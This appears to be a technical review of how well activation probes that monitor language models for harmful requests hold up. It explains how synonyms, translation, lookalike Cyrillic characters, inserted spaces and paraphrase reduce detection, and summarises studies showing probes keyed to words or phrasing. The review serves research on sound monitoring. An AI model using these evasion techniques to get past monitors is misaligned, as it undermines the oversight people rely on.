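# Robustness of activation-based monitors to paraphrase, translation, lookalike characters and tokenization changes

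## What an activation monitor reads and how a change of wording reaches it

An activation monitor is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. It flags whatever its developers trained it to detect, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or conversations in which a wrong answer could hurt someone. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the monitor adds almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors need about a million times less computation than having a second language model check every conversation. Google DeepMind already uses such monitors in its products, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the ones that guard Gemini against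 cyber misuse.

Monitors learn from labelled examples. If most of the harmful examples share a vocabulary, a monitor can do well in testing by responding to that vocabulary alone. It may then miss the same request when it is paraphrased, translated, written in lookalike characters or altered by a space in the middle of a word. These edits are surface changes, which alter a text's form but keep its meaning. How much they reduce the monitor's accuracy depends on what the monitor reads.

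### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, rather than on letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. Common English words usually have their own token, often including the preceding space, while rarer words are split into several. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which is split into "Libert" and "arian". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector (an ordered list of numbers, typically several thousand) that is the same wherever the token occurs. At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

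The model's layers add context to each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as keeping a running sum, called the residual stream, at each token position. The sum starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions, and a small neural network called an MLP transforms what has arrived at each position. In the models discussed here, attention copies information only from earlier positions to later ones. An activation is the value of the running sum at one layer and one position.

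Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how models reassemble words that have been cut into pieces. In Llama-2-7B, attention in the second layer carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding. The model reassembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reassembles "error" badly from "err" and "or". To test their account, they copied the attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which then produced a representation close to "poor". Across twelve models, this reassembly happened within the first 6 to 30% of the layers. The finished word appears at the position of its last token, as *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also found.

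None of this erases the original wording. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts give different activations, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from those activations. A simple classifier may not be able to read everything this algorithm can recover. Still, a developer cannot count on the model having discarded the words and kept only the meaning, and a monitor's training data contain both.

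### The probe

Most of the monitors in this literature are probes, and the simplest of these is a linear classifier on one layer. It computes a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w a vector with one learned weight for each number in h, and b a learned offset. The product w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If s exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, draws out a useful consequence: the score depends only on the component of h along w, and movement in any perpendicular direction leaves it unchanged. A surface change can therefore rearrange an activation heavily and do no harm to the monitor, or move it slightly in the wrong direction and defeat it.

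Developers tend to choose a layer near the middle of the model for a probe to read, because very early layers hold little context and the final one reshapes its contents to predict the next token. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring on the rest. Tsatsos repeated the selection for eight different splits of the training data, and the best-scoring layer in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 12 to 23, so small differences in the training examples can change which layer a probe reads.

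The token position that the monitor reads matters as much. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a position in the middle of a request carries no information about how the request ends. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares two positions that can draw on the whole request: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the fixed formatting tokens that the chat software inserts before the reply. The formatting tokens are the same for every request, so their embeddings don't help a probe tell requests apart, and any trace of the user's words has to arrive through attention. The drawback is that activations at that position also reflect whether the model is about to refuse or comply.

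The alternative to picking one position is pooling, which combines several. For a text of n tokens the common forms are:

- mean pooling, s = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)/n + b;
- max pooling, s = max(w·h₁, …, w·hₙ) + b;
- attention pooling, a weighted average in which the probe also learns, from the activations, how much weight each position deserves.

No method of aggregating across tokens is best in every case. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention and mean pooling did well and the last token did consistently poorly, which they attribute to stakes depending on the whole conversation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scored sentences from a business-ethics domain, found the last token best for environmental content and max pooling best for social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found max pooling worse than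 the last token in all six comparisons, but it fitted the weights at the last token and then applied them to every position, which puts max pooling at a disadvantage.

Max pooling and mean pooling are vulnerable to surface changes in different ways. Under max pooling, a single token can set the score for the whole text, which works well if that token is a reliable sign but badly if someone replaces it. Under mean pooling, each token in a twenty-token text has a twentieth of the weight, so replacing one does less damage, but a short harmful passage in a long harmless text may go undetected. Kramár and colleagues found this dilution in long prompts and switched to a variant of max pooling.

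### A monitor for talk of bribery

Suppose a company wants to flag messages that discuss bribery. Its positive examples look like "The contractor offered the inspector a bribe", and its negative examples look like "The contractor offered the inspector a coffee". The word "bribe" appears in every positive example and in no negative example.

Let t be 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if the text is about bribery and 0 if not. The activations reflect both, so in simplified form the probe's score is αt + βm + b, where α is the weight on the word and β the weight on the concept. Suppose b = −2 and α + β = 4. Every positive example has t = m = 1 and scores +2, and every negative example has t = m = 0 and scores −2, however the 4 is divided. The probe detects only the word if α = 4, and only the concept, as the company wanted, if β = 4. Both versions give the same scores on the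 training data and on any test set built the same way, however large, so neither dataset can show which one the company has.

In practice, developers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, which breaks the tie in favour of whichever signal is strongest in the activations. If the word's mark is twice as long as the concept's and perpendicular to it, the penalty is smallest at α = 3.2 and β = 0.8. A message about a "kickback" then scores −1.2 and passes, while "Bribe was the third word in the spelling test" scores +1.2 and raises an alarm. Such a monitor is a token-identity detector, one whose score depends mainly on which tokens are present and little on what the text means. The example also suggests that this is a matter of degree, and that a real probe will often respond to both the word and the concept.

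Real monitors have raised false alarms of this kind. McKenzie and colleagues used a word-counting classifier to find and remove training examples whose labels could be guessed from words such as "trivial". Their probe still rated "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, according to a summary of the work by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a video game about spreading a virus.

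Consider what happens to the company's sentence under five surface changes.

Substituting a synonym, as in "The contractor offered the inspector a kickback", changes the embedding at one position. The neighbouring words are the same, so attention still combines a contractor, an inspector and an improper payment. The larger β is, the more of the original score remains.

Translating the sentence into Spanish gives "El contratista ofreció un soborno al inspector", which keeps only one of the original content words, "inspector". Translation can also change how finely the tokenizer splits the text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's tokenizer splits text in Bengali, Tamil, Armenian and six other languages almost into single characters. If a probe fails on Bengali text, the cause may be the language, the finer tokenization,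 or both.

Replacing the Latin i in "bribe" with the lookalike Cyrillic і changes the character the computer stores, but a human reader notices nothing. The vocabulary is unlikely to contain the resulting word, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments such as "br", "і" and "be".

Adding a space can break a word in two, as in "A bri be". Subtler edits can also change the tokens, because many tokenizers attach the preceding space to the word. "Bribe" after a space and "bribe" after an opening bracket can therefore be different tokens with different embeddings, even when both are in lowercase.

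A paraphrase can spread a meaning over several tokens. In "The contractor greased the inspector's palm", no single token means bribery. That meaning forms only after attention has combined "greased" and "palm", some way into the network and towards the end of the phrase. A probe that reads an early layer, or the position of "greased", therefore can't detect it. Monitors that rely on sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. These features are learned directions into which an activation is decomposed, with only a few active at once.

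Adding "kickback" to the training set fixes the first case but may not help with the others. A convincing test therefore excludes whole families of wordings from training, which is called family-disjoint evaluation.

### Overlap and shift

Two metrics recur in the experiments. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate) is the share of positives a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of negatives.

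The second measure is closer to how a monitor works in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a deployed monitor needs one threshold that keeps false alarms within a set limit, whereas AUROC averages over many thresholds that nobody would choose. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 but caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR. The best language-model monitor in their comparison caught 55%.

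Both numbers can be the same for two different kinds of failure. The table gives invented scores for the bribery monitor, whose developers used English examples to set the threshold at 0.

| Test texts | Scores, bribery | Scores, harmless | AUROC | Caught at threshold 0 | Caught at the best threshold with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 3.1, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 | −0.9, −1.4, −2.0, −2.6 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
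| Slang | 1.9, 0.6, −1.1, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.4, −1.3, −2.2 | 0.63 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Translation | −0.4, −1.1, −1.7, −2.3 | −4.4, −4.9, −5.5, −6.1 | 1.00 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In the slang row, the scores of positives and negatives overlap, so no threshold separates them. This is ranking loss, and fixing it requires different training data, another layer or another read position. In the translation row, every score has dropped by 3.5 but the order is unchanged, which is threshold shift. The monitor misses every positive at its old threshold, and moving the threshold to −3 fixes this. If the scores shifted upwards instead, the monitor would flag harmless messages.

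AUROC computed on the translations alone is 1.00, which doesn't reveal the problem. TPR at 1% FPR doesn't reveal it either if the researcher recomputes the threshold on translated negatives, so a reader has to check which negatives were used to set it. Comparing monitors at their own fixed thresholds has the opposite defect. Mishra and colleagues note that it mixes up ranking with calibration, because any monitor catches more positives by flagging more texts. Pooling the English and translated test sets lowers AUROC to 0.91, even though the monitor ranks perfectly within each language, because some harmless English texts score higher than some translated positives.

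Threshold shift has been observed across languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) applied a harmfulness direction learned from ten widely used languages to languages with little training text on the web. Harmful and harmless prompts mostly remained well separated, but the harmful ones scored lower. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold. However, *Minionese* (2026) found some cases in the very lowest-resource languages where detection of harm itself fails.

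### When the model loses the text too

A missed detection matters most when the language model can still use the meaning of the text that the monitor missed. If a sentence about bribery is too mangled for the model to interpret, the model can do little with it, and a better monitor would have little to detect.

Models can often still understand a text when its token boundaries change, but some changes make them misread it. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, fed models the same text cut at random into unusual tokens. Across 20 benchmarks, instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance, and up to 90.8% with text cut into single characters. Those are best cases, and performance fell further as the cuts departed from the usual ones, but they show that a model can understand text split in ways it never met in training. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7B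 continued "advanced" with words like "technology" whether the word was intact or cut into "ad" and "vanced", but when it was cut into "advance" and "d", the model treated the "d" as the start of a new word and predicted "raft". They mostly tested words without surrounding text, and a full sentence probably helps the model recover.

Refusal is a poor test of understanding. Aziz and colleagues found models that answered harmful requests even though their activations still marked the requests as harmful, so a model that complies has not necessarily misread anything. A better test is to ask the model directly about the altered text, such as what the contractor gave the inspector. The model might still guess the answer from the surrounding words. To control for this, one can apply the same distortion to the version with the coffee, since a model that has only guessed will give the same answer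 to both.

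## Harmful-request probes that do no better than counting words

The bribery monitor is an invented example, but Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that real detectors of harmful requests have the same defect. Earlier papers had trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and reported nearly perfect accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of probes, tested them on unfamiliar datasets, and concluded that they respond mainly to phrasing and alarming words. The version published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026 adds Wenxuan Zhou as an author and states the same conclusions in its abstract (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

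### Near-perfect accuracy and its collapse

Each probe in the 2025 preprint is a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes of training examples. It takes one activation per request, from the last layer at the request's last token. The models are instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful requests come from seven public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. Most of the harmless ones come from Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions. The researchers used at most 500 requests from each collection.

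They first trained on one harmful and one harmless collection and tested on a held-back fifth of the same data. Accuracy exceeded 98% in every combination. They then trained on Alpaca plus one harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested on collections not used in training. The table gives six of the fourteen results, as percentages of requests classified correctly.

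| Model | Harmful training set | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
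| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each unseen collection contains either only harmful or only harmless requests. Accuracy on HarmBench is therefore the share of harmful requests caught, and the false-alarm rate on Dolly is 100% minus accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50%, whereas a score near zero on HarmBench means the probe classified almost every harmful request as harmless. The Gemma-3-27b probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless requests and none of HarmBench's harmful ones.

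Grammar is a likely explanation. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, such as AdvBench's "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally". A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do very well on the training collections and miss nearly everything in AdvBench and HarmBench. It could do this with little of the language model's processing, since the last token of a question is usually a question mark. Results from other layers fit this account. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful set, probes on the first layer, where attention has gathered context only once, already reached 94 to 98% on familiar collections and caught 23 to 33% of AdvBench. Probes on a middle layer caught 32 to 46% of AdvBench, about as many as probes on the last layer.

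### How much of the collapse is a misplaced threshold

Accuracy at a fixed threshold does not distinguish threshold shift from ranking loss, but the published figures do limit the possible AUROC. The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval missed 71% of HarmBench and flagged 14% of Dolly. Every missed harmful request scored below every flagged harmless one, so at least 0.71 × 0.14, or 10%, of harmful–harmless pairs were in the wrong order. Likewise, at least 0.29 × 0.86, or 25%, were in the right order. The AUROC is therefore between 0.25 and 0.90. Some ranking loss is certain, but with a better threshold the probe could be anywhere from fairly good to worse than chance.

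In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on all but one of 13 datasets and tested them on the missing one, repeating this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at a single position had an AUROC of 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.81 on HarmBench. At 1% FPR, it caught 78% of AdvBench and 24% of HarmBench. Wang and colleagues used a setup that differs in several ways, but the comparison suggests that much of their probes' collapse on AdvBench came from training on a single harmful collection. David and Fomin's AdvBench test was also easier, because the training data still included HarmBench, another list of harmful commands. HarmBench remained difficult even for a probe trained on varied data.

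*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) had earlier found a similar result. Across 18 datasets, AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Fomin's probe at the last layer and the last token of the user's message caught only 43% of HarmBench, though this was more than any of Wang and colleagues' probes caught.

Reading only the last token accounts for a little of the probes' weakness. Last-token probes did poorly at detecting high-stakes conversations, as the previous section described, and Wang and colleagues used only that kind. David and Fomin also tried pooling across tokens, which raised the average AUROC on nine unseen datasets from 0.90 to between 0.92 and 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B.

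### The word-count comparison

If a probe really uses what the language model understands, it ought to beat a classifier that understands nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same requests. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and in the harmless training examples. It then scores a new text with words w₁ to wₙ by adding up the evidence from each:

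score = log(P(harmful)/P(harmless)) + Σ log(P(wᵢ | harmful)/P(wᵢ | harmless))

A word ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones adds log 10 to the score, and a word equally common in both adds nothing. The score is a weighted sum, like a linear probe's, but it uses word counts instead of activations. Other versions used pairs and triples of adjacent words, which capture fragments of phrasing such as "how to make". Accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 on familiar collections, and most combinations exceeded 0.95.

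The result shows that vocabulary and short phrases are enough to tell the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. It does not separate trigger words from phrasing, since "bomb" and "how to" both count as evidence. It also does not show whether the probes rely on the same cues, because classifiers with equal accuracy can use different ones, as the two versions of the bribery monitor did.

One could look for shared cues by checking whether the probe and the word counter make the same mistakes. These test sets contain too few mistakes to show much, because each has at most 200 requests (a fifth of at most 1,000), and a probe with 99% accuracy gets about two of them wrong. The unseen collections, where the probes made hundreds of mistakes, would be far more informative, but Wang and colleagues report word-count results only for familiar ones. If a word counter caught and missed the same HarmBench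 requests as the probe, that would be strong evidence for their view. It might not, since the high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues clearly beat a word-statistics classifier on unfamiliar data.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. It compares a probe for detecting attacks on a computer-using AI agent with a very simple baseline, and tests the probe on harmless changes to the screen. It concludes that these controls undermine the claim that the probe detects malicious content, but do not rule out that it partly does.

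### Removing the harm and keeping the phrasing

A better way to find out what a probe uses is to change one thing in the text and see whether the probe's classification changes. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these "cleaned prompts", changing their sentence structure but not their meaning. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and the named harmful collection.

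| Model | Harmful collection | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The correct label for a cleaned prompt is "harmless", so an accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe still flagged about three out of four. The preprint is confusing on this point. According to its description of the set-up, a probe that understands harm should do worse on cleaned prompts, which makes sense only if the correct label is "malicious". In that case, 24.4% would be a success. But in the discussion of the paraphrases, high accuracy means correctly recognising harmless text, which confirms that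 the correct label is "harmless".

The probes still flagged most of these prompts after cleaning had removed the trigger words, so they must have been responding to the phrasing or to something else that marks a text as coming from a particular collection. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from its activations 89% of the time. If every AdvBench example in training is harmful and every Alpaca example is harmless, a probe can get the label right just by recognising the source. But source recognition isn't the full explanation, since accuracy in Fomin's experiments also fell by about 12.5 points on unseen datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

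The threshold may also be a problem for the cleaned prompts. Replacing the harmful content changed the verdict on about a quarter of them, so the content has some influence. The replacement may have lowered the other prompts' scores too, but not below the threshold. The training data contained no harmless requests in AdvBench's style, so training had no way to place the threshold between harmful and harmless requests of that style. An AUROC for original against cleaned prompts would show how well the probe's scores separate the two. If it were high, a few cleaned examples might be enough to correct the threshold, whereas a value near 0.5 would mean that the probe does not detect the harm at all.

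Changing the classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4b, logistic regression and a small neural network both scored 99% on familiar data but 23 to 30% on cleaned prompts. Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation, and the original and cleaned prompts overlapped. This overlap is weaker evidence, because a probe can also use directions along which activations vary little.

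The recovery after paraphrasing supports the claim that phrasing matters, since the wording changed while the meaning stayed harmless, but it doesn't show that the probes classify paraphrased requests well. These probes tend to label anything unfamiliar as harmless, as they did with the harmful requests they missed in HarmBench and AdvBench, and they may have done the same with the paraphrases. The experiment lacks a control that paraphrases the original harmful requests. If the probes also labeled those harmless, the apparent recovery would be a new failure. GPT-4o's style may also have made the cleaned prompts look more like the harmless training data, because an earlier OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's instructions.

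### What the language model can tell

The language models themselves could classify the requests that the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4b, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B directly whether each request was malicious, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of those in Alpaca and Dolly. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding.

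However, a model may work out whether a request is harmful only when it is asked to. The activation at the end of an ordinary request might then contain a weaker or less accessible version of the answer. David and Fomin tested something close to this. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on unseen HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91, and the share caught at 1% FPR rose from 24% to 45%. With the meaningless labels "A" and "B", the AUROC was almost as high, at 0.90, so the word "malicious" in the instruction can't have caused the improvement in ranking. But at 1% FPR, the probe with meaningless labels caught only 4.5%, compared with 24% without any instruction.

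### Alarming words in harmless requests

To test for trigger words, Wang and colleagues used the safe part of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of them, compared with 5 to 21% of Dolly's ordinary requests. The difference suggests that the alarming words contribute to the false alarms, but XSTest doesn't completely isolate their effect, because "How to kill a Python process" also has the phrasing of a harmful question. Comparing it with "How to stop a Python process" would change only the word.

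McKenzie and colleagues made that kind of comparison while looking for weaknesses in their own monitor, using about 100 difficult prompts they wrote by hand. When they deleted "emergency" from the message about a food delivery and an emergency exit, the probe no longer rated it as high-stakes. One example can't establish an error rate, but it ties the false alarm to a single word more directly than the XSTest figures do.

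The word's influence traces to the training data, which McKenzie and colleagues generated with GPT-4o. A classifier that only counted words labeled 88.9% of that data correctly. "Emergency", "crisis" and "safety" were among the best signs of high stakes, while "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. The probe learned some of the association despite the researchers' filtering.

Signal words caused misses as well as false alarms. Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious situation, and ethical language could disguise an unethical request, as in prompts advocating "responsible money laundering". In one request involving a jammer, an attention probe gave "jammer" a high score for stakes but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", so it rated the request as low-stakes.

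## Harmful and harmless requests that share the same words

*False Sense of Security* found that word counts alone can separate common collections of harmful and harmless requests. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A text-only baseline that used words and pairs of adjacent words had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on that data, which leaves little room for a probe to do better. Researchers need harmful and harmless requests made of the same words to test whether a monitor responds to meaning or only to particular words.

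### Contrast pairs

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often chat models refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. It contains 250 harmless prompts, 25 of each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, innocent meaning, another sets violence in a video game or a sport, and another asks for definitions of crimes. The researchers made small edits to these prompts to create 200 harmful counterparts, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright, including 24 of the 25 set in games, sports and similar contexts. The researchers attribute this to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to particular words.

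A word counter fails on these pairs because "kill", "how" and "can" are as common in the harmful prompt as in the harmless one. Only "Python process" and "person" distinguish the two, and a classifier that was not trained on those words has no evidence for either label. To classify both prompts correctly, a monitor has to combine "kill" with its object. Every prompt in XSTest, harmful or harmless, is a question, which removes the cue that probably misled the probes of Wang and colleagues.

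### The margin over a text-only baseline

Tsatsos used these pairs to measure how much information a probe adds beyond a prompt's words. The ten harmless prompt types have eight harmful counterparts, because two types about discrimination share one, as do two about privacy. Tsatsos grouped each harmless type with its counterpart, trained the probe on seven of the eight groups and tested it on the other, repeating this until every group had been the test group. Keeping counterparts together matters because they share the same alarming words. The probe was a logistic regression on the average activation of a prompt's last eight tokens, at a layer chosen using only the seven training groups.

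On the same eight splits, Tsatsos trained four text-only classifiers. The one that used only prompt length performed near chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. The one that used single words reached 0.68, and adding word pairs made no difference. The best classifier counted sequences of three to five characters and reached 0.73. This is well above chance, so the pairs of harmful and harmless requests still contain some verbal cues. The classifier with word pairs reached 0.96 on one of the eight groups but only 0.52 on another.

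The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier. They beat it on every group in all four language models. This is good evidence that a probe can use more than word counts when word counts are not enough to classify its training data.

The advantage was smaller on prompts from another source. *OR-Bench* (2024) is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, with a smaller set of toxic prompts. Tsatsos took 1,319 of its hardest harmless prompts and 655 toxic ones, added 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca, and tested classifiers trained on all of XSTest on this mix. The two AUROC columns below measure how well the classifiers separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful. The last three columns give the share of each kind of prompt that the probe flagged at its default threshold, a harm probability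 of 0.5.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic flagged | Harmless but alarming flagged | Everyday flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.73 | 0.64 | | | |

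The probes' margin over the text-only classifier ranges from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama, where the uncertainty intervals overlap. The probes hardly ever flagged everyday instructions, but they flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful. Some of these false alarms may be labelling errors, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process and nobody checked them independently for this study.

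Thresholds carried over even less well than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second set, because those prompts scored lower. Tsatsos also applied the same probes to successors of each model, which its developers or DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point. On the DeepSeek versions, the AUROC on the second set changed by at most 0.04, but the probes flagged more of the harmless but alarming prompts, between 38 and 68%.

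### Same topic, different request

XSTest's pairs often differ in topic as well as harm, as when one request is about a Python process and the other is about murder. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) sets a harder test by keeping the topic the same and changing only the requested action. For example, one request might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and its partner might ask for help adapting the program to attack someone. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one by hand, accepting 450 across four separate collections, the main one containing 70.

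Schwarz fitted each probe to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, with no such pairs in the training data. For each number in the activation, the method takes the highest value across the request's tokens. It then averages these vectors separately for the harmful and the harmless requests, and the difference between the two averages is the weight vector w. Schwarz set the threshold at the score that 95% of another 100 harmful AdvBench requests exceeded, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to five language models' activations on the 70 pairs.

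| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

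The broad test compares 320 further AdvBench requests with the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest. Near-perfect scores on it are little evidence that the probes detect harm, because AdvBench consists of commands and XSTest of questions. The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, whereas those of Wang and colleagues flagged 40 to 80%. Grammar may explain much of that gap too. Schwarz's harmful training examples were commands, so a question would look harmless to the probes, while Wang and colleagues used harmful collections made up mostly of questions. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can handle alarming words in general.

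On the matched pairs, the probes flagged nearly every harmful request and most of the harmless ones. Length may have contributed. Requests in the main collection have 20 to 38 words, far more than XSTest's short questions. The highest value at any token can only stay the same or rise as a text gets longer, so length can change the score regardless of what the text is about.

Text-only classifiers trained on the same 200 requests fell from an AUROC of about 0.98 on the broad test to between 0.54 and 0.57 on the pairs, barely better than guessing. The probes scored 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs, so they picked up something about the requests that word counts from the same training data missed, though not enough to be usable as a filter.

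### Right order, no usable threshold

The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in at least 58 of the 70 pairs. Schwarz calls the share of pairs in the right order "pair ranking", and it ranged from 0.829 to 0.929. Four invented scores show how such a probe can still have no threshold that works.

Suppose a probe scores two pairs of requests. In the malware pair, the harmful request scores 9 and the harmless one 7. In the tax evasion pair, the harmful request scores 5 and the harmless one 3. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, so pair ranking accuracy is 1.00. But a threshold of 8 misses the harmful tax request, a threshold of 4 flags the harmless malware request, and a threshold of 6 makes both mistakes. Every threshold misclassifies at least one of the four requests. The AUROC is 0.75, because the harmless request scores higher in one of the four comparisons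 between a harmful and a harmless request (5 against 7).

Each score is the sum of a topic part, which is 8 for malware and 4 for tax evasion, and an action part, which is +1 if the requested action is harmful and -1 if it is harmless. The two requests in a pair share a topic, so the harmful one always scores 2 higher. But the topics differ by 4, so a harmless request about malware scores 7 while a harmful request about tax evasion scores only 5. A deployed monitor sees one request at a time and has no paired request to compare it with.

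As a check, Schwarz shuffled harmless requests among pairs of the same broad category, and average pair ranking fell to between 0.712 and 0.880. The drop was clear for four of the models and borderline for Qwen 2.5 32B. The order within true pairs therefore depends partly on how closely the two requests match.

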